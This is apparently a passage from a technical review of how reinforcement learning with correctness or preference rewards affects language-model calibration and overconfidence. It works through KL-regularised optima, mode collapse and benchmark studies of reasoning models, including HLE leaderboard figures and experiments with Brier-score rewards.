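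RLVR can therefore cause overconfidence only on questions for which the model hasn't learned the right answer, and it will face such questions after training. A general tendency to commit to its favourite answer can carry over to these questions. On questions that the model can't tell apart, the favourite gets an average reward of 0.6 and the alternative 0.4, so the reward gap is 0.2 and the same formula applies. The table shows the favourite's final probability when it starts at 60%.

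| Beta | Favourite's reward is higher by 1 | Favourite's reward is higher by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 65% |
| 0.5 | 92% | 69% |
| 0.1 | over 99.9% | 92% |
| 0.01 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Developers use values of beta at or below the lowest in this table, where the penalty hardly restrains sharpening. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) describes 0.001 as common, and Ma and colleagues set beta to zero in their own training runs.

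GX-Chen and colleagues asked when the optimum concentrates on few responses. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z:

π*(y₁) / π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp((R(y₁) − R(y₂)) / β)

If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at beta = 0.001 the optimal policy makes the better one e¹⁰⁰ (about 2.7 × 10⁴³) times as likely as the other. A learned reward rarely gives two responses exactly the same score, so with a weak penalty the optimal policy puts almost all its probability on a single response. This holds even if the score difference is only noise in the reward model.

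If the rewards are equal, as they are for all correct responses in RLVR, the exponential factor is 1. A correct response that is 15 times as likely as another under the reference policy is therefore still 15 times as likely at the optimum, regardless of beta. GX-Chen and colleagues call this a form of mode collapse, because the optimum gives rare correct solutions little probability. But the imbalance comes from the reference policy, and the optimum preserves it.

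The formula also shows when a single temperature can correct the overconfidence, as it did for Anthropic's models in 2022. The reward adds a term to the favourite's log-odds, whereas a temperature divides them. At beta = 1, a reward gap of 1 raises 60% to 80% and 90% to 96%. Restoring the 60% takes a temperature of about 3.5, and restoring the 90% takes about 1.5. One temperature can correct both only if the reward gap grows in proportion to the reference policy's log-odds, and nothing guarantees that it does under other training recipes.

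### Whether training collapses onto one response

Ma and colleagues make the stronger claim that when training rewards only correctness and the objective has no term that encourages varied output, any optimal solution puts all its probability on one correct response. In their proof, the expected reward is a linear function of the probabilities, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of distributions, where one response has probability 1.

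However, the function can reach the same maximum elsewhere. If a question has three correct responses, a model that gives each of them a third of the time gets the same average reward as one that always gives the same correct response. Ma and colleagues acknowledge in their appendix that any distribution over correct responses is optimal, but then restrict their conclusion to the corners, where a single response has all the probability. The proposition shows that a collapsed model is optimal, but not that training produces one.

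*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) examines what breaks this tie. With a KL penalty, the optimum approaches the reference policy restricted to its correct responses as the penalty's weight, beta, shrinks towards zero. In the paper's toy case, three correct responses have reference probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, and two wrong ones have 25% each. The optimum approaches 20%, 44% and 36% for the correct responses, so it keeps their variety.

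A real network may be unable to represent that distribution exactly, in which case the result depends on how the objective ranks the distributions it can represent. Dymetman compares a distribution that is correct 93% of the time and close to the ideal split with one that is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single response. The concentrated one scores higher when beta is below about 0.06. So a weak penalty can favour collapse, even though its theoretical limit preserves variety.

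The case for collapse through the dynamics of training comes from Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*. They analyse a model that chooses among a few outcomes and follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in continuous time. The ratio between the probabilities of outcomes i and j then changes according to

d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

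where a, the advantage, is an outcome's reward minus the current average reward. Each advantage comes multiplied by the outcome's own probability, because the model samples a likely outcome more often and so reinforces it more often.

Suppose a question has two correct answers, to which the model gives probabilities of 40% and 20%, while wrong answers share the other 40%. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.6, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.4. The push toward each answer is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 for the more common answer and 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 for the rarer one. Training therefore widens the gap between them, although both are equally correct.

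With rewards of 0 and 1, the equation from Sinha and colleagues supports a milder conclusion than their claim that the resulting collapse is inevitable. The advantage of a correct answer equals the share of responses that are still wrong, so the push toward correct answers weakens as the model improves and would vanish if every response were correct. In the example, the ratio between the two correct answers grows from 2:1 to about 8:1 by the time 99% of responses are correct. The model comes to favor one answer heavily, but it keeps producing the other for a long time. The equation describes training without a KL penalty, and adding one makes the optimum keep the ratio at 2:1.

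The effect was strong in one of their experiments, where an agent moved through a grid with two end points that earned the same reward. There were 35 paths to one end point and 7 to the other. The researchers trained the agent with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the common version of RLVR that compares each reward with the group's average. The agent found both end points early, but by the end of training nearly all its samples went to the one with 35 paths. Similarly, an answer that many chains of reasoning reach can crowd out an equally good answer that few reach.

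Sinha and colleagues also trained Gemma 3 4B, a small language model, on three kinds of puzzle with several valid answers. After GRPO, samples from the model covered 16%, 32% and 10% of the valid answers. When they divided each answer's reward by its frequency in the group during training, the samples covered 44%, 90% and 61%.

Concentration leads to overconfidence only where the model makes mistakes. Mathematics problems usually have one right answer, so correct responses agree even when they reach it through different chains of reasoning. If a model puts all its probability on correct responses, its self-consistency and accuracy are both 100%, whether it uses one chain of reasoning or a thousand.

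Ma and colleagues argue from continuity that a model that is nearly certain on a training question will also be nearly certain on questions that differ only slightly from it, even though the right answer can change abruptly. For example, changing one number in a problem may make the old solution wrong while the model still gives it almost the same probability. The argument is plausible, but measurements are needed to establish how far the certainty extends beyond the training questions and how often the model is certain of a wrong answer.

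### A final token that copies the reasoning

The probability of the final answer token has a separate problem: the token only has to fit the reasoning before it, as in the example of 12 times 12. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026) tested how strictly this holds for three Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*. The two tasks were answering multiple-choice questions about common sense and labeling prompts as safe or unsafe.

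The researchers sampled 64 responses per question before doing any reinforcement learning of their own. The models assigned the final token a probability above 0.99 in 94.6% to 99.9% of the responses, depending on the model and the task. Their accuracy on the test questions for the same tasks was only 67% to 82%.

In a second experiment, a model's reasoning was replaced with reasoning from another question that had ended in a different answer. The model's final answer switched to match the inserted text in 92% to 100% of cases, and the model again gave its answer a probability close to 1. This probability measured how clearly the preceding text pointed to one option. It can't have reflected any assessment of the answer, because the inserted reasoning was about a different question.

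Yaldiz and colleagues infer that RLVR can't repair this signal, because it only makes some of the model's existing responses more likely, and almost none of them ended in a moderate probability that training could reinforce. This explains why overconfidence persists under RLVR, but it doesn't show that RLVR creates overconfidence, since the token's probability was already close to its maximum before RLVR.

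Yaldiz and colleagues also report much better calibration in models that they trained with cross-entropy on the correct labels. But those models answered without reasoning, so the comparison changes both the training objective and whether the model reasons. The experiments cover one model family and tasks with a short list of options. The effect might be weaker for longer answers that contain several tokens where more than one choice is still plausible.

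### A preference for confident wording

RLHF can also make a model's wording overconfident. In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) examined base models, instruction-tuned models, reward models and human preference datasets to find where confident wording originates. They identified RLHF as a key contributor and found that the people who compare responses are biased against expressions of uncertainty.

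They had first asked nine models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and versions of LLaMA 2, 284 multiple-choice questions. With a plain prompt, only 5% of the answers expressed any certainty or doubt. When they prompted for such expressions, or for step-by-step reasoning, 20% of the answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong. Those that expressed doubt were wrong more often, 68% of the time, so the wording did carry some information.

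A model that merely stops hedging will sound sure of itself, because readers treat a plain statement much as they treat a claim of certainty. In an experiment with 25 participants, Zhou and colleagues showed the beginnings of answers to difficult trivia questions and asked whether people would rely on the answer or look it up. Participants relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on statements such as "I'm certain it's".

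The KL formula shows how a mild preference can remove almost all hedging. Suppose a reference policy hedges 70% of its wrong answers and 30% of its right ones, and the reward model deducts 0.5 for a hedge whether or not the answer is correct. At beta = 0.1, the odds of hedging fall by a factor of e⁵, or about 148. The model then hedges 1.5% of its wrong answers and 0.3% of its right ones. A hedge is now stronger evidence that an answer is wrong, but hedges are rare. If a user assigns a confidence of 0 to hedged answers and 1 to the rest, the AUROC falls from 0.70 to 0.51, so such a preference would damage discrimination as well as calibration.

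These numbers are invented, and the size of the deduction in any particular reward model has to be measured. Zhou and colleagues tested models from 2023, whose developers may since have changed their instructions to annotators. The mechanism requires only that the reward falls when a response expresses doubt.

### What each cause predicts for the three signals

The proposed causes make different predictions about the scores that researchers and users measure.

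| Proposed cause | Verbalised confidence | Agreement between samples | Probability of the final answer token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward without a penalty for miscalibration | No direct push | Rises, even on questions the model gets wrong | Little room to rise after reasoning |
| Reward that favours the model's own favourite | No direct push | Rises, more so at low beta | Little room to rise after reasoning |
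| Likely correct answers crowding out rarer ones | No direct push | Rises where a question has several right answers | Little room to rise after reasoning |
| Final token copying the reasoning | No effect | No effect | Near 100%, with or without reinforcement learning |
| Preference for confident wording | Rises | No direct push | No direct push |

When the reward depends only on whether the answer is correct, a confidence level stated after the answer cannot change it. The same answer gets the same reward whether it is followed by "60%" or "95%", so on average the update should not push the model towards either number. The number can still drift, because the same network weights produce both it and the reasoning, but the reward does nothing to correct it. Doubt that the model expresses earlier, within the reasoning, can affect the answer. Training makes such doubt more common if it tends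 to lead to useful checking, and rarer if it tends to lead the model away from right answers.

Whether a study finds more or less overconfidence can depend on how it measures confidence. In the experiments of Ma and colleagues, training that rewarded only correctness increased positive calibration error when they used the probability of the whole response as the confidence, but reduced it when they used verbalised confidence. A finding about token probabilities doesn't necessarily apply to the confidence expressed in the answers, which is all that some users can see.

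Sharpening can even improve calibration at first. Nakkiran and colleagues found that pretrained models reasoning step by step in mathematics can start out with too little agreement between their samples. Raising the agreement brings it closer to the models' accuracy, and they become overconfident only when it rises above that accuracy. This fits the results for the instruction-tuned models in the same tests. When reasoning step by step, they were still underconfident on grade-school problems, where the majority answer was usually right, and overconfident on competition-level problems.

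## Comparing released reasoning models with ordinary ones

One way to look for effects of training is to test finished models. Three studies from 2025 did this, and their conclusions seem to conflict. Mei and colleagues found reasoning models overconfident. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found them better calibrated than ordinary models, which are trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Zeng and colleagues found them better calibrated on reasoning problems, but not consistently on factual questions. All three studies measured verbalised confidence in models from early 2025 or before, which are now several generations old. None tested whether a reasoning model's repeated answers to the same question agree too often.

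### High confidence in wrong answers

Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five benchmarks, asking for a confidence between 0 and 100. On two older benchmarks, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MMLU (academic subjects), every model got more than 90% right. Accuracy was 10 to 20 points lower on GPQA (graduate-level science) and StrategyQA (questions that require several implicit steps). It was below 40% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that includes only those GPT-4 had answered wrongly at least once.

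On the three harder benchmarks, stated confidence was typically above 85%, often even for wrong answers. Because confidence changed little with difficulty, the expected calibration error (ECE) depended mostly on accuracy. Across the benchmarks, the correlation between accuracy and ECE was −1 for Gemini and nearly as strong for DeepSeek R1 and o3-mini. Claude, the best calibrated of the four, had a correlation of −0.69. Five benchmarks are few for estimating a correlation, but the pattern is close to that of a model that always states 100% confidence, whose ECE equals its error rate.

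Mei and colleagues also varied the reasoning effort of Claude and o3-mini. On GPQA, going from low to high effort raised their average accuracy by 10.8% and lowered their ECE by 5.5%. On SimpleQA, accuracy rose only slightly and the ECE rose much more, probably because longer reasoning can help a model work out a chemistry problem but can't supply a fact it never learned.

The researchers then looked at the questions the models got wrong at every effort level. Accuracy on these is always zero, so the ECE equals the mean confidence. Mean confidence rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort. The level of confidence means little here, because the questions were selected for their wrong answers. The increase is informative, because confidence should have fallen if the extra reasoning had exposed the errors.

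Mei and colleagues didn't put the same questions to ordinary models. They mention that GPT-4 was better calibrated before RLHF, but that result comes from token probabilities, a different signal. Their study therefore shows that these four reasoning models were overconfident, but not that they were more overconfident than ordinary models.

### Better calibrated than their counterparts

Yoon and colleagues compared six reasoning models with ordinary counterparts from the same four families, all with about 32 billion parameters. One of the six, Qwen3, served as its own counterpart because users can switch off its thinking mode. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets. Two of these, TriviaQA and NonambigQA, contain factual questions, and the other four are the mathematics and non-mathematics parts of two multiple-choice tests, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. The models stated their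 confidence by choosing one of ten labelled ranges, from "almost no chance" (0 to 10%) to "almost certain" (90% to 100%).

The researchers counted 33 of the 36 comparisons in which the reasoning model was better on every calibration metric. Their full results contain a fourth exception. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B has a higher ECE than its non-reasoning counterpart on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro (0.105 against 0.094). The results also list identical figures on all six datasets for two different models, QwQ and Qwen3 in thinking mode. This is probably a copying error, and it puts six of the 36 comparisons in doubt. Most of the remaining comparisons still favour the reasoning models.

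Yoon and colleagues attribute the advantage to the way reasoning models explore alternatives and backtrack. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 edit R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's reasoning on the factual questions, then asked the reasoning model for an answer and a confidence based on the edited text.

| Reasoning given to the model | ECE, TriviaQA | ECE, NonambigQA |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.195 |
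| Without phrases such as "I think" and "maybe" | 0.109 | 0.262 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.341 |
| None | 0.150 | 0.359 |

Removing the alternatives and backtracking from the reasoning made the ECE about as bad as having no reasoning at all, while accuracy hardly changed. But this left only the steps that supported the final answer, and such a one-sided argument could raise the model's confidence even if exploring alternatives had never helped it judge its answers. The experiment does show that the stated confidence depends on the doubts and alternatives in the text.

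Two other experiments avoid this problem. In one, Yoon and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at regular intervals and asked each time for an answer and a confidence. The Brier scores of reasoning models improved as the reasoning progressed, but those of ordinary models did not improve consistently. In the other, they gave ordinary models three examples of exploratory reasoning to imitate. The ECE of one of them, GLM-4, fell from 0.338 to 0.126 on NonambigQA.

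Examples in a prompt don't change a model's weights, so at least part of the advantage comes from how the model reasons before it states its confidence. Reinforcement learning may have taught reasoning models to reason this way, but a model can benefit from it without that training. When the researchers made reasoning models reason for longer by adding the word "Wait", calibration didn't reliably improve, which fits the mixed effects of reasoning effort that Mei and colleagues found.

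### Separating distillation from reinforcement learning

Zeng and colleagues separated two ways of producing a reasoning model, distillation and reinforcement learning. In distillation, developers train a model to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one. DeepSeek made R1-Distill-Qwen-32B this way, fine-tuning the base version of Qwen2.5-32B on 800,000 examples, 600,000 of them long chains of reasoning. Another developer then trained that model with reinforcement learning on mathematics to make Skywork-32B. Zeng and colleagues compared both with the ordinary, instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-32B. They also compared three similar models with 14 billion parameters, where the reinforcement learning used coding tasks. Finally, they tested two much larger models, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

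The next table shows their results on the 60 AIME problems, which each model attempted five times. The last column adds the ECE to the accuracy. For a model that is overconfident at every confidence level, this sum equals the mean stated confidence.

| Model | Type | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy plus ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Ordinary | 9.7% | 0.752 | 0.695 | 85% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Distilled | 65.7% | 0.240 | 0.813 | 90% |
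| Skywork-32B | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 51.3% | 0.183 | 0.928 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Ordinary | 11.3% | 0.760 | 0.670 | 87% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | Distilled | 46.7% | 0.342 | 0.847 | 81% |
| DeepCoder-14B | Distilled, then reinforcement learning | 57.7% | 0.222 | 0.873 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Ordinary | 23.0% | 0.570 | 0.798 | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Reinforcement learning | 68.0% | 0.136 | 0.942 | 82% |

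### Does higher accuracy explain the lower error?

Accuracy in the table ranges from 10% to 68%, but the estimated mean confidence stays between 80% and 90% for every model except Skywork-32B. Distillation cut the ECE of the 32-billion-parameter model by about 0.51 because the model solved far more problems, while its mean confidence seems to have risen slightly. Higher accuracy, rather than lower confidence, also explains why DeepSeek-R1 is better calibrated than DeepSeek-V3, and why DeepCoder-14B is better calibrated than the distilled model it came from.

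Skywork-32B is different. Its accuracy was 14 points lower than the distilled model's. If its confidence had stayed the same, its ECE would have risen from 0.240 to about 0.38, but it fell to 0.183. The model must therefore have stated lower confidence, by about 20 points on the estimate in the table. AUROC also rose from 0.813 to 0.928, so its confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones.

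Generalising from this one step would be risky. With 60 problems, much of the gain in AUROC could be due to chance, even with five attempts at each. The drop in accuracy is also odd, because the extra training was in mathematics. Yoon and colleagues tested the same two models and found that the reinforcement learning raised accuracy and lowered ECE on both sets of mathematics questions, but AUROC fell slightly, from 0.677 to 0.647 on one set and from 0.842 to 0.824 on the other.

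The factual questions in Yoon and colleagues' study are a better test of the accuracy explanation, because long reasoning does little to help a model recall facts. On NonambigQA, GLM-Z1 was less accurate than its ordinary counterpart, GLM-4 (57% against 64%), but it had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.721 against 0.643). R1-Distill-Qwen-32B was also slightly less accurate than Qwen2.5-32B, but had a lower ECE (0.195 against 0.297). In these cases the reasoning models stated lower confidence than their ordinary counterparts.

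### Conflicting results on factual questions

Zeng and colleagues found no such advantage on SimpleQA. The ordinary Qwen2.5-32B had an ECE of 0.623, the distilled model 0.702 and Skywork-32B 0.624. On SimpleQA and a second factual benchmark combined, the ordinary model declined to answer 2,492 questions, the distilled model 76 and Skywork-32B 63. Almost all of the fall in "I don't know" replies therefore came before the reinforcement learning. The distilled model was built from the base model, so it never had the instruction tuning in which the ordinary model probably learned to say "I don't know".

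For a fairer comparison, Zeng and colleagues also scored the models on only the questions that both the ordinary and the reasoning models had attempted. All three models were right about 17% of the time. Distillation made overconfidence worse, raising the ECE from 0.591 to 0.640, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.600. In the 14-billion-parameter trio, distillation raised the ECE from 0.598 to 0.692, and reinforcement learning lowered it only to 0.684. DeepSeek-R1 had a much lower ECE than DeepSeek-V3 on the questions both attempted (0.317 against 0.496), but it was also more accurate.

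Both studies compared Qwen2.5-32B with R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on factual questions, but the distilled model was better calibrated in one and worse in the other. The questions differed in difficulty, but the way the researchers asked the models for their confidence probably explains part of the discrepancy. Zeng and colleagues asked for a percentage, while Yoon and colleagues offered labelled ranges. When Yoon and colleagues repeated their test with plain numbers, the distilled model lost its advantage on NonambigQA: its ECE was 0.380, against 0.374 for the ordinary model. The reasoning model had the higher ECE in three of the four pairs they retested.

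However, the reasoning models kept their advantage in discrimination. With plain numbers, they had a higher AUROC in all four pairs on both factual datasets. On NonambigQA, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 0.770, against 0.672 for its ordinary counterpart. This advantage is therefore more useful to someone who needs to pick out the most doubtful answers than to someone who needs the number itself to be right.

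### What finished models can't settle

A reasoning model can be better calibrated than an ordinary model and still be overconfident. In the main results of Yoon and colleagues, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B stated a mean confidence of about 69% on NonambigQA and was right 49% of the time. Its ordinary counterpart stated about 81% and was right 52% of the time. The reasoning model was therefore overconfident by about 20 points, compared with about 29 for the ordinary one. This resolves most of the conflict between the studies, since Mei and colleagues compared confidence with accuracy, while Yoon and colleagues compared reasoning models with ordinary ones.

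The comparisons also can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the ordinary models had been trained with it too, to follow instructions and align with people's preferences. Some of the reasoning models, such as R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, had only learned to imitate another model's reasoning. An ordinary model and a reasoning model can also differ in training data, the order of training stages, the reward and the length of reasoning, all at once.

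Skywork-32B and DeepCoder-14B come closest to a test of how reinforcement learning affects confidence, because researchers also measured the distilled model that each started from. But comparing a model before and after training can't show which part of the training changed its confidence. Extra training, new problems or longer responses could each have an effect, whatever the reward. To separate these effects from the reward's, researchers have to train copies of one model on the same questions with different rewards.

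### Calibration figures for the models of 2026

Newer figures are scarce because developers rarely mention calibration in their reports. The main public source is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a benchmark of 2,500 difficult questions by subject experts. Scale Labs asks every model for its confidence and publishes a root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error on its *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard. Like ECE, this measure averages the gaps between confidence and accuracy, but it squares them first and then takes the square root of the average, so large gaps count for more.

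The table's 2025 results come from Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*. The May 2026 figures come from the Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam*, which cites the leaderboard, and the February figures come from an earlier version of that article. The last column shows the error that a model with the same accuracy would have if it always claimed to be certain.

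| Model | Date of figures | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | April 2025 | 8.0% | 83 | 92 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 20.3% | 34 | 80 |
| GPT-5 Pro | February 2026 | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
| Kimi K2.5 | May 2026 | 24.4% | 67 | 76 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | May 2026 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |
| Muse Spark | May 2026 | 40.6% | 50 | 59 |
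| GPT-5.4 Pro | May 2026 | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | May 2026 | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has the highest accuracy in the table, but its calibration error is only 3 points below that of a model that always reports 100% confidence. GPT-5.4 Pro is almost as accurate and much better calibrated. Its calibration error is 11 points lower than GPT-5 Pro's, but its accuracy is 13 points higher, so the improvement may come from higher accuracy rather than lower stated confidence.

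Calibration errors have fallen overall. In August 2025, 28 of the 33 models on Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard had an error of 70 or more. In late November 2026, the top-ranked model had an accuracy of 54.8% and an error of 39. The second-ranked model was less accurate, at 46.5%, but had the lowest error on the leaderboard, at 20. Errors among the top ten ranged from 20 to 57, excluding the newly added Sonnet 5.5, which had no calibration figure.

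A model can have a low calibration error on HLE even when its confidence has little relation to its accuracy. In April 2025, o3 had an error of only 34, compared with 83 for o1. Han and colleagues found that o3's confidence scores were spread almost evenly from 0 to 100, with no clear relation to accuracy. When they replaced the scores with random numbers, the error was 36, which was not significantly worse. o3's error was lower because it stated lower confidence. Even on GSM8K, a set of simple mathematics problems, it stated a mean confidence of only 84% while getting almost 97% right.

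Random confidence scores are a useful baseline for the newer models too. They average 50%, so their calibration error shrinks as a model's accuracy approaches 50%. The ten highest-ranked models of November 2026 have accuracies between 36% and 55%, so random scores would give an error below 36, the error they gave for o3. Eight of the nine published errors for these models are above 36. The models may still tend to give correct answers higher confidence than wrong ones, but the leaderboard doesn't report AUROC, which would measure this.

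HLE probably makes models look more overconfident than they are in ordinary use, because its makers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time answered incorrectly, and because some of the reference answers are wrong. According to the *Humanity's Last Exam* article, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect, and the benchmark's team partly replicated the finding. The figures above are for the original benchmark. In September 2026, the Center for AI Safety released a new version of HLE-Rolling, a revised edition with corrections from outside experts and some harder questions.

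## Training runs that isolate the effect of the reward

To isolate a reward's effect on confidence, researchers have to train the same model on the same questions and change only what is rewarded. Few experiments do this. The closest are one that compares successive versions of a model, one that tracks a model's confidence during RLVR, and one that compares two training runs, where only one run's reward depends partly on the model's stated confidence.

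### Base, supervised and preference-trained models

Nakkiran and colleagues ran over 650 evaluations of Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Google models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested base models, which have had only pretraining, and versions tuned to follow instructions. The questions came from two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of factual questions. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for mathematics, after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and used self-consistency as the measure of confidence.

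Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered without reasoning. Models with under a billion parameters were about as well calibrated as the largest, so good calibration didn't depend on ability. Many of the instruction-tuned versions were miscalibrated, and most of those were overconfident.

Instruction tuning usually combines supervised training on good replies with training on preferences, so this comparison can't show which of the two harms calibration. Mistral-7B and two models built from it allow the effects to be separated. One adds supervised training, and the other adds both supervised training and direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred response more likely relative to the other. It has the same aim as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. When these models answered in full sentences, the DPO version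 was badly miscalibrated and the other two were much better calibrated.

This result fits the theory that a proper loss preserves calibration, since supervised training uses the same log loss as pretraining. But it comes from one family of small models from 2023, and the last stage added new data as well as a new objective. DPO also trains models toward what people prefer, so the result is only weak evidence about RLVR.

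The underconfidence of base models that reason step by step counts against the idea that long reasoning alone causes overconfidence.

Yaldiz and colleagues trained three Qwen3 models with a correctness reward on 500 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test. They used the probability of the final answer letter as the confidence. In the smallest model, accuracy rose from 67.5% to 73.7% and the ECE fell from 0.299 to 0.244. Mean confidence, estimated by adding the ECE to the accuracy, rose from 97.4% to 98.1%. It also rose by about one point in the larger models. The ECE fell because the models got more questions right, while the letter's probability stayed near its maximum. The supervised version of the smallest model, which answered without reasoning, had an ECE of 0.074 but was hardly more accurate than before training.

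### Confidence during a correctness-only run

Ma and colleagues recorded confidence while they trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, using a reward for correct answers and with thinking mode off. Mean confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The variance in confidence fell from 0.006 to about 0.001, so by the end nearly every response had almost the same score. Positive calibration error, which counts only overconfident groups of answers, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

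The researchers report the rise in positive calibration error as a result on the 2024 AIME exam, but the two values match their averages over five mathematics tests. Those averages use the probability of the generated response as the measure of confidence, and the meaning of the numbers depends on that choice. The table compares this measure with verbalised confidence on the same five tests.

| Confidence signal | Stage | Accuracy | ECE | Positive calibration error | AUROC |
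|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response probability | Before training | 49.0% | 0.311 | 0.312 | 0.796 |
| Response probability | After training | 60.4% | 0.248 | 0.362 | 0.749 |
| Verbalised | Before training | 46.4% | 0.435 | 0.426 | 0.609 |
| Verbalised | After training | 57.4% | 0.372 | 0.363 | 0.532 |

Positive calibration error fell for verbalised confidence, although the model became more confident. Its accuracy rose by 11 points, while its mean stated confidence rose only from about 90% to 95%, assuming it was overconfident throughout.

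The rise in the other signal, positive calibration error, is also doubtful. It adds up only some of the terms in the ECE, so it can't exceed the ECE, yet the table lists 0.362 after training against an ECE of 0.248. Ma and colleagues must have calculated it differently from the formula they give, and it is hard to say what the increase means without knowing how.

The clearest sign of damage is the drop in AUROC (last column) for both signals. AUROC doesn't improve merely because a model gets more questions right. After training, the stated confidence was barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

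### Two copies trained with different rewards

Damani and colleagues ran the most direct test. They trained copies of one base model, Qwen2.5-7B, on the same 20,000 questions, without a KL penalty. The questions came from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each training question came with eight paragraphs, but a third of the questions lacked one of the two necessary paragraphs, and another third lacked both.

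One copy got only the correctness reward. The other had to state a confidence c after its answer, and its reward was

reward = y − (c − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The second term is the Brier score of that single answer. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one with 90% confidence earns −0.81. A wrong answer with 10% confidence loses only 0.01.

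The researchers then tested the models on HotpotQA questions that came with both paragraphs needed to answer them, and on six other tests of factual knowledge, mathematics, science and common sense.

| Model | Test questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | HotpotQA | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
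| Before reinforcement learning | Six other tests | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness reward | Six other tests | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | Six other tests | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness reward probably raised stated confidence by the same amount on HotpotQA and on the other tests, although it seems to have improved calibration on HotpotQA and harmed it on the others. Accuracy plus ECE rose from 93% before training to 100% afterwards in both cases. On HotpotQA, accuracy rose by 23 points, more than confidence did, so ECE fell. On the other tests, accuracy hardly moved, so the extra confidence increased ECE. Both rows for this model fit the pattern of constant near-certainty.

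In one of their published examples, Damani and colleagues asked both trained models who won the Oceanography Society's Jerlov Award in 2018, and both named the wrong person. The model trained with the correctness reward stated 100% confidence. The other stated 25%, after writing that the person it had named was not well known in oceanography.

### How much of the effect comes from the question

The two models got different prompts. The model trained with the Brier term wrote an analysis of its uncertainty before giving a number, as it had in training. The correctness-only model had never stated a confidence during training, so after it answered, the researchers appended the start of a sentence for it to complete with a number from 0 to 100.

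To separate the prompt from the reward, they also tested each model the other way round.

| Reward | Writes an uncertainty analysis | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, six other tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | No | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness | Yes | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| Correctness and Brier | No | 0.09 | 0.26 |
| Correctness and Brier | Yes | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The Brier term still improves calibration in this check. Even without the analysis, the model trained with the term is far better calibrated than the other model is with an analysis.

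The evidence that the correctness reward does harm is weaker. When the correctness-only model analyses its uncertainty, its ECE on the other tests is 0.39, compared with 0.40 for the model before training. That may be the fairer comparison, because the untrained model was also prompted to analyse its confidence. In two repetitions with other starting models, the ECE on those tests stayed at 0.48 for OLMo-2-7B and rose only from 0.28 to 0.29 for Qwen3-8B. In a third run, which trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics instead, it rose from 0.45 to 0.49 on tests of other subjects.

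The models in these runs were already heavily overconfident before RLVR when asked for a number, so the runs don't show that RLVR ruins calibration. The correctness reward didn't penalize overconfidence, and in some runs it raised the models' stated confidence to 100%.

### What carries over to other questions

The Brier-trained model's calibration transferred unevenly across the six tests, which the average doesn't show. It was better calibrated than the correctness-only model on TriviaQA (ECE of 0.06 versus 0.38) but worse on CommonsenseQA (0.30 versus 0.09).

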